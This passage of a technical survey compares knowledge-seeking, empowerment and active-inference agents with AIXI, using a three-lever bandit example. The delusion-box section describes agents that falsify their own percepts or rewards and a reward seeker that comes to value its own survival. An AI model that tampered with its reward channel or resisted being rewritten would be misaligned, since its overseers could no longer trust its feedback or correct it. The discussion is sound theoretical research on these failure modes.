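Only the relative-entropy agent has a reason to prefer B to the coin. After one pull of B it knows its environment, so every lever scores 0 and it has no preference among them. In environment 1 it might leave B, which gives a reward of 1, and pull C for the rest of its life. Aslanides and colleagues describe knowledge seeking as reducing the trade-off between exploring and exploiting to exploring alone, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing a lever once it has nothing left to learn.

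The first pull of the noisy lever B gives only 0.28 bits on average, and the second gives 0.18. All the pulls together can give at most 1 bit, since that is all the agent has to learn.

### Why a coin distracts two of them

The entropy of a percept has two sources, uncertainty about the environment and noise within it:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)=\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)}_{\text{information gain}}+\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

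Lever B's 1 bit is all information gain, and lever C's is all noise. The noisy version of lever B has 0.28 bits of information gain and 0.72 bits of noise. If every environment in the class is deterministic, the noise term is zero, so the Shannon and relative-entropy agents maximize the same quantity.

The Shannon agent is indifferent between B and C, the coin, only when the environments have equal weights. If environment 1 has a weight of 0.4, B's entropy falls to 0.97 bits while the coin's stays at 1. The agent pulls the coin, which leaves its belief unchanged, so it faces the same comparison in the next cycle. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because ten pulls of the coin total 10 bits and replacing any one of them with B lowers the total to 9.97. The agent keeps pulling the coin indefinitely and never learns which environment it is in. The square agent does the same, because the coin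 scores −0.5 and B scores −0.52.

The relative-entropy agent's immunity to noise depends on how the designer represents chance. Suppose the agent runs for ten cycles, and the designer replaces the random coin with 1,024 deterministic versions of each environment, one for every list of ten flips. The mixture $\xi$ stays the same, so AIXI, which depends only on the mixture's predictions, behaves as before. But each flip now rules out half the remaining lists, which the relative-entropy agent counts as one bit of knowledge about its environment. It therefore prefers the coin, just as the Shannon agent does. Its behaviour depends on which environments the designer mixed as well as on the mixture's predictions.

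Programs that stop producing output can also lead the agent to choose uninformative actions. Leike and Hutter give an example with two environments and two actions. With probability 0.1, action α returns percept 0 in the first environment and percept 1 in the second; otherwise the interaction ends. Action β returns 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Without normalisation, the entropy formula gives β a score of 0.5 and α 0.43, so the agent picks β, even though β cannot help it tell the environments apart. Normalisation changes the scores to 0 for β and 1 for α.

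### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. According to Leike and Hutter's restatement of the later results, the Shannon and relative-entropy agents both have this property in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Optimality here is measured by the agent's own score, not by reward. The result is still striking because AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal for its own objective.

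An argument for the Shannon agent with a bounded horizon shows where the difference comes from:

1. Let the true environment $\mu$ be deterministic. It predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w_\mu$.
2. By dominance, the agent's log loss over its whole life is at most $-\log_2 w_\mu$ bits. Its surprises therefore die out, and it comes to expect almost none from its own policy.
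3. Suppose that another policy would still surprise it by $s$ bits in $\mu$. Log loss is never negative, so the mixture expects at least $w_\mu s$ bits from that policy.
4. The agent follows the policy from which it expects the most surprise, so it must expect at least $w_\mu s$ bits from its own. By step 2, $s$ has to go to zero.

AIXI stops exploring when a safe action is good enough. The Shannon agent has no such alternative to exploring, because it assigns no value to predictable actions.

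Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, designed the relative-entropy agent for stochastic environments. It works with any countable class of environments and any prior, including the class of all stochastic computable environments. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which a Bayesian reward seeker generally does not. They also show that it doesn't treat noise as information, which is consistent with a class that contains the fair coin as a single random environment.

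Another of their results is that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more afterwards. But this caution lasts only while the agent has other things to learn. Suppose the three-lever machine has an extra lever, T, which is equally likely to freeze the display for ever or to be harmless, and the first percept after pulling it reveals which. Pulling T gives 1 bit, as does pulling B with equal weights. Over two pulls, B followed by T gives 2 bits, while T followed by B gives only 1.5, because half the time the display freezes before the agent gets to B. The agent therefore pulls B first. It then has nothing else to learn, so it pulls T.

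Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite lifetimes, near-optimal versions of the Shannon and relative-entropy agents are limit computable, so a program can approach them. For exactly optimal versions they prove only a bound one level higher, $\Delta^0_3$, and they doubt that it can be improved. These upper bounds are the same as for AIXI when it counts all rewards received, so they give no evidence that replacing reward with knowledge makes the ideal agent easier to compute.

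### Predictive information

Ay and co-workers proposed predictive information as the objective, which is the mutual information between past and future sensor values. It is 0 when the sensors read a constant display, because nothing varies, and also when they read a series of coin flips, because past flips don't help predict future ones.

In the version of Biehl and colleagues, the agent chooses a sequence of future actions and compares the next $k$ sensor values with the $k$ after them:

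$$\mathfrak{M}^{\mathrm{PI}}=I\big(E_{t:t+k-1};\,E_{t+k:t+2k-1}\,\big|\,a_{t:t+2k-1}\big).$$

The capital letters stand for sensor values that are still unknown. For two pulls, $k$ is 1. With equal weights, pulling B twice gives "win, win" or "lose, lose" with equal probability, so the first result determines the second and the pair scores 1 bit. Every other pair scores 0, because A never varies, two flips of the coin are independent, and the result of B gives no information about the result of A or C. The agent therefore starts with B.

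The motive disappears as soon as the agent acts on it. Once the agent sees "win", it knows which environment it is in, so both results of B, B are certain and every pair of actions scores 0. The 1 bit came entirely from the agent's ignorance of its environment. The objective lasts only if the environment keeps producing new variation that later repeats, as with a lever that shows a random word in each odd cycle and shows it again in the next even one.

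Pulling the noisy lever B twice scores only 0.10 bits of predictive information, although the two pulls yield 0.46 bits of information about the environment. Predictive information measures only the information that one half of the observations provides about the other half, so it is a poor substitute for knowledge seeking when evidence accumulates slowly.

This objective changes in universal reinforcement learning because a policy can react to percepts. Suppose an agent flips the coin, pulls A after "heads" and flips again after "tails". The second percept is "steady" exactly when the first was "heads", so the two share 1 bit of information. The coin is still random, but the agent created this connection by reacting to the first percept, which it could not do with a fixed sequence of actions.

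A utility on histories does not reward the trick either. The natural choice scores two percepts by how much the first raised the probability of the second, with both actions held fixed:

$$u=\log_2\frac{\xi(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)}{\xi(e_2\mid a_1a_2)}.$$

For the coin followed by A, both probabilities of "steady" are 1, so the score is 0. The mutual information under a reactive policy instead divides by the overall probability of "steady" under that policy, which a single history does not determine. A utility agent can therefore reproduce the version with fixed action sequences, but not the one that rewards an agent for making its own world regular.

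### Empowerment

Empowerment, the measure of influence from Klyubin and co-workers, treats the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the message and a later sensor value as what arrives. It is the capacity of this channel, the most information that any choice of actions could carry through it:

$$\mathcal{C}(h)=\max_{p(a)}\,I(A;E\mid h).$$

The distribution $p(a)$ is hypothetical. The agent uses it to measure how much it could do from a given situation, then takes the action that leads to the situation with the highest capacity. In a deterministic environment, this is the situation from which it can reach the most distinguishable results. The model has to predict further ahead than the actions being evaluated, because each action's score depends on what the agent could do afterwards.

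For the three levers, one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, because each lever has its own words and the display therefore always shows which lever the agent pulled. The coin's randomness doesn't lower this value, since "heads" and "tails" both identify lever C. Uncertainty about the environment doesn't lower it either, since "win" and "lose" both identify lever B. Empowerment is therefore 1.58 bits after any first pull, so the agent is indifferent between the levers and may never find out which environment it is in.

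A longer horizon changes nothing for this machine. There are nine possible sequences of two pulls, but Biehl and colleagues measure only the information that the actions carry into the last sensor value, which depends only on the last lever pulled. Looking further ahead matters only if actions have lasting effects.

The original agent knows how its environment works and observes the state directly. When it has to learn, its empowerment depends on which beliefs it uses. For example, suppose a box has two working buttons and a dead one. In one possible environment, the left button lights a red lamp and the right button a green one. In the other, the colours are reversed. The dead button leaves the box dark in both. If the agent gives the two environments equal weight, it can choose between light and dark but cannot control the colour, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once it knows the wiring, its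 empowerment rises to 1.58 bits.

Biehl and colleagues score the first press with the complete posteriors the agent has now, averaging over the possible results of the press. One-step empowerment after the press is then 1 bit for every button, so the agent has no reason to try a live one. A utility on histories instead uses the beliefs the agent will have after it sees the result. A live button then leads to 1.58 bits and the dead button to 1 bit, so the agent explores. Averaging the environments first never raises the capacity. Scoring histories therefore gives an empowerment maximiser a reason to learn that it lacks when scoring fixed action sequences.

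Biehl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Karl and co-workers in which an approximate version of empowerment performed well on standard tasks, such as balancing on two legs, without any external reward. A fallen robot can do less than a standing one, so in this case pursuing empowerment also serves the intended task.

### A lever that pays well and ends all variety

The best action can differ between objectives. Suppose the three-lever machine gets a new lever, D, and the agent knows what it does. Pulling D gives a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one, but from then on the display shows "full" whichever lever the agent pulls. For each first lever, the table gives the best value of each objective over two pulls, undiscounted and with equal weights. For empowerment, it gives the capacity after the first pull.

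| Objective | A first | B first | C first | D first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 | **2** |
| Percept entropy | 1 | **2** | **2** | 0 |
| Information gain | **1** | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| Predictive information | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | **2** | **2** | **2** | 0 |

The reward maximiser pulls D immediately, and no policy could do better. The empowerment maximiser never pulls it, because after D its actions would no longer affect what it perceives. Until D is pulled, the new lever gives the agent a fourth distinguishable result, which raises its empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits.

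The relative-entropy agent avoids D only until it has pulled B. After that it expects to learn nothing from any lever, so D is as good as the others. The tie in the information-gain row shows why these agents need a discount or a fixed lifetime. An agent that always looks exactly two cycles ahead can put off pulling B forever and still expect the same 1 bit each time.

None of the agents makes a mistake by its own standard. Whether D is good or bad depends on what the designer wanted, which an intrinsic motivation does not specify.

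### Agents that can falsify their own percepts

The levers give the agent accurate feedback, but a real agent might be able to tamper with its sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examined what such an agent would do under different objectives. According to the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

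Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. The box runs a program that can replace each observation before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes this program as part of its action. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. Four agents then face the same choice. They share AIXI's form but have different utilities:

- The **reward seeker** programs the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an agent that pulls lever A for 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71.
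- The **goal seeker** gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes two cycles and achieving it takes ten, a probability of $2^{-8}$, or 0.4 per cent, is enough.
- The **prediction seeker** gets 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box display something trivial, since the real environment might surprise it.
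- The **knowledge seeker** tries to minimise the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history. The box cannot help, because every environment that contains a box predicts exactly what the agent's own program will display. To eliminate more of them, the agent has to look at the real environment.

The reward seeker can falsify its reward without changing the rest of its observation, so it still sees the world. The goal and prediction seekers have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer see it.

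The other intrinsic motivations give different results. The relative-entropy agent gains nothing from a display it wrote itself. For an empowerment maximiser, however, the box is close to ideal. If a switch disconnects the levers and lets the agent choose each new display from 1,000 words, its one-step empowerment becomes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, far more than the levers offer. The agent then fully controls its sensor values, though it influences nothing else.

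Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the environment can replace that program only with a simple one that makes the box report a reward of 0. An optimal reward seeker with a box receives 1 exactly as long as its program is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This goal can also stop the agent from exploring. If the environment deletes the agent for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action and never finds out whether the danger has passed. The knowledge seeker keeps exploring the real environment, though the threat of deletion makes it more cautious.

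### Objections to the delusion-box argument

Ring and Orseau present most of these conclusions as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. For the knowledge seeker, they claim only that an optimal agent that already knows its true environment will not consistently use the box. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly but do not prove it.

Their knowledge seeker also uses the square score, which treats coin flips as a source of knowledge. It would avoid the delusion box but could still keep pulling lever C forever. Resisting self-deception and resisting distraction are separate properties. Of the objectives considered here, only expected information gain has both, provided that the class models random outcomes as random.

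Another objection is that the goal seeker cheats because its utility is defined only on observations. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead, and cites examples from his 2012 paper in which such agents choose not to deceive themselves. He compares them to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they foresee that it would harm their health and family, which they care about now.

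In the lever example, the score would be the machine's actual payment, which the model treats as a hidden state, rather than the payment on the display. If the agent programs the display to show 1 while it pulls A, it still believes that the machine pays 0.6, so it gains nothing. This score is a function of the complete posteriors, and also of the history, because the history includes the action that programmed the display. A utility agent in the general form therefore need not deceive itself, and Ring and Orseau's result applies to the particular utilities they chose.

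Hibbard accepts that his solution needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler and worse problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply works for an agent with a fixed set of hidden states that its designer understands, but a universal agent has no such set. Its mixture contains every program that could produce its percepts, and these programs need not share any internal variable. A designer who wants the agent to care about real payments would have to identify what counts as a payment in each program.

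## Specifying an active-inference agent

Active inference replaces AIXI's reward, and it also changes how the agent forms beliefs and how it turns scores into actions. The table compares AIXI with the four parts that Biehl and colleagues separated in a model that Friston and co-workers published in 2015:

| Part | Active inference, 2015 version | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Bayesian, with a small set of hidden states | Bayesian, over all computable environments |
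| Approximation | variational, with independent factors | none |
| Objective | expected free energy | expected reward |
| Action selection | random choice that favours good scores | the policy with the highest value |

### Variational free energy

Let $z$ stand for everything about the past that the agent has not observed, which means the hidden states and the parameters of its model. Because the exact posterior $q(z\mid h_{<t})$ is often too expensive to compute, variational inference takes an approximate belief $b(z)$ from a simpler family and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

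$$\mathcal{F}[b]=\sum_z b(z)\log\frac{b(z)}{q(e_{<t},z\mid a_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is easy to compute for any single $z$, because it is a product of the model's own probabilities. By the product rule, it equals $q(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})\,q(z\mid h_{<t})$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal{F}[b]=\underbrace{-\log q(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})}_{\text{surprise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(b\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\big)}_{\text{gap to the exact posterior}}.$$

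The surprise does not depend on $b$, so minimising the free energy over $b$ makes the gap as small as possible within the family. The gap is never negative, so the free energy is an upper bound on the surprise.

Suppose the agent pulls the noisy lever B and sees "win". This lever shows "win" with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2. With equal prior weights, the surprise is 1 bit. If the agent keeps its prior belief of 0.5 for each environment, the free energy is 1.32 bits. Moving to the exact posterior, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the free energy by 0.32 bits, making it equal to the surprise.

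Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*) also write free energy as the sum of an accuracy term and a complexity term. The accuracy term measures how badly the believed states predict the percepts, and the complexity term is the relative entropy of the new belief from the prior. For the exact posterior in the example, the accuracy term is 0.72 bits and the complexity term is 0.28 bits. When the percepts are already known, minimising free energy therefore discourages changes of belief that do not improve the prediction of those percepts.

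### The mean-field approximation

The 2015 model uses a mean-field family, which treats each hidden state and each group of parameters as independent of all the others:

$$b(\hat{x}_{0:t-1},\theta)=\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}b_\tau(\hat{x}_\tau)\,\prod_i b_i(\theta_i).$$

With ten states and 20 cycles, the agent stores 20 lists of ten probabilities instead of one probability for each of $10^{20}$ sequences, but it can no longer represent dependencies between the states in different cycles.

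The lever example shows how serious this can be. Suppose the hidden state includes the environment's number, and the agent has pulled A twice. The exact posterior gives probability one half to environment 1 in both cycles and one half to environment 2 in both. A mean-field belief that gives each environment probability one half in each cycle would also give positive probability to a switch between environments, which the model rules out, so the gap would be infinite. The smallest possible gap is 1 bit, which the agent gets by giving probability one to the same environment in both cycles. If it settles on environment 2, it expects "lose" from B and expects to learn nothing from pulling it.

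Biehl and colleagues mention that variational methods generally tend to become overconfident. In the lever problem, the designer can avoid this by making the environment's number a parameter, because a single factor then covers all cycles.

The 2015 version applies the approximation only to what the agent has learned from the past, and uses the exact model to predict the consequences of future actions. A 2016 version also approximates the future states, so it needs a separate approximate belief for every sequence of actions.

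### Preferences as a prior over percepts

The designer of an active-inference agent expresses the agent's goals as a probability distribution $p^d(e)$ over percepts, with high probabilities for the percepts that the agent should seek. The agent has no separate reward. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent as maximising the evidence for a model that is biased towards favourable outcomes. It treats any reward as one kind of observation, with its own preferred values.

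Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) note in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a preference distribution can be understood as proportional to exponentiated reward. The logarithm of the preference is then the reward plus a constant.

For the three levers, let the preferences be 0.5 for "win", 0.3 for "steady", 0.1 for "lose" and 0.05 each for "heads" and "tails". Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −1.74, −3.32 and, for both "heads" and "tails", −4.32. If we rescale the logarithms so that "lose" is 0 and "win" is 1, "steady" is 0.68, slightly more than its payment of 0.6. These preferences therefore favour A over B a little more than the payments do.

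### Expected free energy in two forms

Expected free energy $G$ scores future actions, and lower is better. Leaving out the history, the score for one pull is

$$G(a)=\underbrace{\sum_{\hat{x}}q(\hat{x}\mid a)\,\mathrm{Ent}\big(q(e\mid\hat{x})\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(e\mid a)\,\|\,p^d(e)\big)}_{\text{risk}}.$$

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the percept that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Risk is the difference between the percepts the agent predicts and those it prefers.

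*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, a 2024 paper, also gives a form with information gain and utility. To get from one to the other, split the risk into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(e\mid a)\,\|\,p^d(e)\big)=-\mathrm{Ent}\big(q(e\mid a)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p^d(e)\big].$$

The percept's entropy minus the ambiguity is the mutual information $I(e;\hat{x}\mid a)$, which is the expected information gain about the hidden state. Adding ambiguity and risk therefore gives

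$$G(a)=-\underbrace{I(e;\hat{x}\mid a)}_{\text{information gain}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log p^d(e)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}.$$

Now let the hidden state record the environment's number and the last lever pulled. With equal weights on the environments, the scores in bits are:

| Lever | Ambiguity | Risk | Information gain | Expected log preference | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
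| A | 0 | 1.74 | 0 | −1.74 | 1.74 |
| B | 0 | 1.16 | 1 | −2.16 | **1.16** |
| C | 1 | 3.32 | 0 | −4.32 | 4.32 |

With one pull left, B has the best score, so the active-inference agent pulls B, whereas a reward maximiser pulls A. The difference comes from the information gain, not the preferences. Without the information gain, B would score 2.16 and the active-inference agent would also pull A. The agent pulls B to gain one bit of information, which it cannot use because it has no pulls left afterwards.

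The result also depends on how sharp the preferences are. If the designer cubes all five probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, their order stays the same, but A's advantage in expected log preference grows from 0.42 to 1.27 bits. That outweighs the one bit of information, so the agent takes A. An active-inference designer therefore has to decide how much a preferred percept is worth in bits, whereas tripling every reward would not change a reward maximiser's choice.

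Some versions attach preferences to hidden states instead of percepts. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) presents both options. If the preference of 0.3 for "steady" becomes 0.15 for each environment after lever A, and the other levers' preferences carry over in the same way, all three scores stay the same. But if the designer gives 0.29 to environment 1 after A and 0.01 to environment 2, A's score rises to 3.21. The agent would then avoid A because it might be in environment 2, even though pulling a different lever cannot change which environment it is in.

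### Longer plans and softmax selection

In the literature, the score for several pulls is usually the sum of the scores for the individual cycles. This ignores the connections between percepts and can count the same information twice. Pulling B twice gets $1.16+1.16=2.32$, as if each pull provided a new bit. Scoring both percepts together gives 3.32, because the first percept already determines the second. Lower scores are better, so the sum makes B, B the best pair, but its joint score is worse than that of B, A, which is 2.90.

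The agent then draws a sequence of actions at random from a softmax distribution,

$$p(a_{t:T})\propto e^{-\gamma G(a_{t:T})},$$

with $G$ in nats. It carries out the first action and repeats the whole process in the next cycle. The number $\gamma$, called the precision, determines how strongly the agent favours better scores. For one pull of the levers:

| Precision $\gamma$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
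| 1 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0.01% |

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the choice becomes deterministic. Reinforcement learning often uses softmax to make an agent explore. Biehl and colleagues consider this unnecessary for many objectives that already reward exploration. They also describe an interpretation in which low precision means that choosing an action carefully takes a lot of effort.

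### The novelty term

The information gain in $G$ concerns hidden states. In 2017, Friston and co-workers added a novelty term for learning about the model's parameters, which Biehl and colleagues generalise to any of the parameters. This term is the mutual information $I(e;\theta\mid a)$ between percept and parameters, and the agent subtracts it from $G$.

If the designer moves the environment's number from the hidden state into the parameters and leaves only the last lever in the state, knowing the state no longer tells the agent what B will show. B's ambiguity then rises from 0 to 1 bit and its score from 1.16 to 2.16, so without the novelty term the agent would take A. Subtracting B's novelty of 1 bit brings its score back to 1.16, and the agent takes B again.

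Papers also define ambiguity differently. Biehl and colleagues average over the unknown parameters before computing ambiguity, whereas Nuijten and colleagues compute it as if the parameters were known and then average. Under Nuijten and colleagues' definition, B's ambiguity stays at 0 after the move, so subtracting novelty has a different effect on the total. A designer who combines terms from different papers can easily count the same information twice.

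### Expected free energy when the history is the hidden state

Biehl and colleagues showed that a model with the history as its hidden state makes the same predictions as a Bayesian universal agent, but they did not work out expected free energy for that model. The following derivation applies their definitions to it:

1. The new state $\hat{x}_t=h_{<t}a_te_t$ contains the new percept. Anyone who knows the state therefore knows the percept, and the ambiguity is zero.
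2. Only risk remains. The model's prediction is the mixture $\xi$, so
$$G(a)=-\mathrm{Ent}\big(\xi(\cdot\mid ha)\big)-\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\log p^d(e).$$
3. Each parameter value now stands for an environment $\nu$ with weight $w_\nu$, so the novelty term becomes $\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$. This is exactly the information gain that the relative-entropy knowledge seeker maximises.

Without novelty, minimising $G$ thus means maximising percept entropy plus expected log preference. If all percepts are equally preferred, this is the objective of the Shannon knowledge seeker, the agent that seeks surprising percepts. The score also fits the general form of a utility agent, with

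$$u(h_{1:t})=\log\frac{p^d(e_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

The table compares the choices of hidden state for one pull. Every row has the same environments, beliefs about them and predicted percepts.

| Hidden state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and last lever | 1.74 | 1.16 | 4.32 |
| Last lever, without novelty | 1.74 | 2.16 | 4.32 |
| Last lever, with novelty | 1.74 | 1.16 | 4.32 |
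| History, without novelty | 1.74 | 1.16 | 3.32 |
| History, with novelty | 1.74 | 0.16 | 3.32 |

C improves from 4.32 to 3.32 because the state now includes the coin's result. An agent that sees "heads" learns which history it is in, and $G$ counts this as one bit of knowledge. The same happens in a smaller model whose state records the environment and the displayed word. With novelty, B's one bit also counts twice, as percept entropy and as information about the environment.

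The change can alter what the agent does. Suppose the preferences are 0.3 for "steady", 0.2 each for "win", "heads" and "tails", and 0.1 for "lose", and the agent knows it is in environment 2. A scores 1.74 in either model. If the state records the last lever, C scores 2.32, so the agent pulls A. If the state is the history, C scores 1.32, so the agent keeps flipping the coin, even though it prefers "steady" to both "heads" and "tails". Novelty doesn't prevent this, because the agent has nothing left to learn about its environment.

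So the translation preserves the agent's predictions and its expected reward, but not its expected free energy.

### Does action selection follow from variational inference?

Proponents of active inference say that perception and action both minimise a single quantity. Biehl and colleagues tested this by looking for a generative model for which ordinary variational inference produces the 2015 scheme. They found none in the literature and could not construct one.

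In the basic model, future actions are independent of past percepts, so no amount of updating can make the agent favour one action over another. Biehl and colleagues therefore built a model in which the history determines future actions through a softmax of their exact Bayesian scores. Writing $\pi$ for the agent's distribution over action sequences, the variational free energy of this model is

$$\mathcal{F}[b]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\sigma),$$

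where $\sigma$ is the softmax. The two terms have no variable in common, so the agent can minimise them separately, and the approximate belief $b$ has no effect on its actions.

The 2015 scheme connects the terms by computing the softmax from $b$, which replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma_b$. But the approximate belief then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction inside the free energy, because it is part of the model as well as the approximation to it. Biehl and colleagues conclude that the result is, strictly speaking, no longer a variational free energy. Friston was one of the two reviewers of their published paper, but this does not mean he accepted the conclusion.

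The objection matters less for behaviour than for the derivation, at least when $\gamma$ is fixed. If $\pi$ can be any distribution over action sequences, it can match $\sigma_b$ exactly for every $b$. The second term is then zero, so the $b$ that minimises $\mathcal{F}$ also minimises the total. An agent that first updates its beliefs and then applies softmax gets the same result. In the full 2015 version, the agent also infers $\gamma$, and its approximation treats $\gamma$ and the actions as independent although the model connects them. The second term is then generally positive, and reducing it can move the agent's beliefs about the world away from the best approximation to the posterior.

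### Where the drive for information comes from

Millidge and colleagues question the use of expected free energy as the objective. The usual argument for it starts from the free energy principle, according to which everything in an organism changes so as to minimise free energy. The organism must then expect its actions to minimise future free energy, or it would not be that kind of system. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument presupposes a definition of future free energy, and that expected free energy is only one candidate.

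They propose a different one, the free energy of the future. It keeps the form of variational free energy and averages over the percepts that the agent predicts. The two differ in one term:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{free energy of the future}&=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\hat{x}\mid e)-\log\tilde{p}(e,\hat{x})\big],\\ \text{expected free energy}&=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\hat{x}\mid a)-\log\tilde{p}(e,\hat{x})\big].\end{aligned}$$

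Here $\tilde{p}$ is the model biased towards the preferred percepts. The free energy of the future uses the belief about the state held after the percept, as variational free energy does, while expected free energy uses the belief held before it. The two differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive for information is built into the definition of expected free energy and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

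They add that the free energy of the future discourages exploration because it penalizes information gain. This seems too strong for the biased model they use for expected free energy, $\tilde{p}(e,\hat{x})=p^d(e)\,q(\hat{x}\mid e)$. With exact beliefs, the belief terms cancel and only $-\mathbb{E}[\log p^d(e)]$ remains, so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. This still supports their main point, since an indifferent agent has no reason to explore for its own sake.

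Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future, the relative entropy between what the agent predicts and what its biased model prefers, for percepts and states together. When the percept is already known, this reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so the same quantity can serve for perception and planning. Expected free energy does not have this property. With exact beliefs, the three objectives give these scores for the levers:

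| Lever | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.74** | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| B | 2.16 | **1.16** | **1.16** |
| C | 4.32 | 4.32 | 3.32 |

The last column equals the risk alone, so it agrees with expected free energy when the hidden state is the history, because the ambiguity is then zero. It makes coin flips attractive to the agent in the same way. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge the extra exploratory term, which draws the agent towards outcomes that its model cannot predict.

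Proponents also defend expected free energy for its generality. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as a fairly universal objective and notes that its terms occur in optimal Bayesian design and in control as inference. These shared terms show that the objective is related to established ones, but they do not explain why an agent should weigh information and preferences equally.

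### Planning as variational inference in 2025 and 2026

Another approach, planning as inference, treats preferred outcomes as evidence and infers which actions would lead to them. This can make an agent too optimistic. If the lever agent weights each percept by its preference, A and B both get 0.3, since B's average is $\tfrac12\times0.5+\tfrac12\times0.1$. But if the agent pulls B, the weighting also raises the probability it assigns to environment 1 to $0.25/0.3\approx0.83$, although its preferences are no evidence about the machine. Nuijten and colleagues describe a 2024 correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and co-workers that removes this optimism. The corrected method maximises expected reward, so it still has no separate incentive to seek information.

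Nuijten and colleagues obtain that drive by adding "epistemic priors" to the model. They define expected free energy with preferences over states, and choose each prior to supply a missing term:

- A prior on plans favours those that lead to a wide spread of states. Together with the preferences, this gives the risk.
- A prior on states favours those with predictable observations, which gives the ambiguity.
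- A prior on observations and states favours those that would teach the agent most about the parameters, which gives the novelty.

They prove that the variational free energy of the extended model is then

$$\mathcal{F}[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(u)}\big[G(u)\big]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]+\text{constant},$$

where $u$ is a plan, $p$ is the original model and $q$ is now the agent's belief about the future. The middle term is a complexity cost for beliefs that depart from the model. Minimising the whole expression over plans gives a softmax, with the complexity cost and the prior cost of each plan added to $G$. An earlier paper with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), called its version of the result the "Expected Free Energy theorem".

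This answers much of Biehl and colleagues' criticism, because perception, planning and the drive for information now come from one functional of the same general form. But the epistemic priors are exponentials of the terms they are meant to produce. The proof shows that expected free energy can be written as a variational free energy, but not that the free energy principle requires it. The priors also depend on $q$, the belief the agent optimises, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. The new functional therefore isn't an ordinary variational free energy either, by the strict standard Biehl and colleagues applied to the 2015 scheme.

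The construction may be more useful for building planners than for justifying the objective. Nuijten and colleagues note that earlier methods needed special procedures, such as searching a tree of plans. They report that the epistemic priors produced information-seeking behaviour in their experiments. The joint belief about states and actions also gives a probability for each action in each state, so the agent can follow a policy rather than only a fixed plan.

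In October 2026, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extended the priors to the parameters that determine how states change. This matters for the translation into universal reinforcement learning because of how Nuijten and colleagues define novelty. Their novelty term measures what an observation adds to the agent's knowledge of the parameters once the agent knows the state. If the state is the history, it already contains the observation, so the term is zero. The newer prior measures what the change of state adds to that knowledge, which for histories is the information gain about the environment. The October paper also adds a correction for planning over policies, because variational free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing its actions at random.

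## Testing claims that the two formalisms choose the same actions

Papers that compare active inference with reward maximisation often call two agents equivalent after showing that some of their formulas match. The stronger claim is that both agents take the same actions after every history.

### A procedure for judging equivalence

An agent's next action depends on four things, so there are four comparisons to make:

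1. Beliefs: do both agents give every percept the same probability after every history and action? Two agents with the same model can still differ here if one of them approximates its posterior.
2. Objective: do both rank policies in the same order? Adding a constant to every policy's score changes nothing.
3. Planner: do both look equally far ahead, and do both consider policies that react to percepts?
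4. Action rule: do both take the best action, or does one choose at random with a bias towards good actions?

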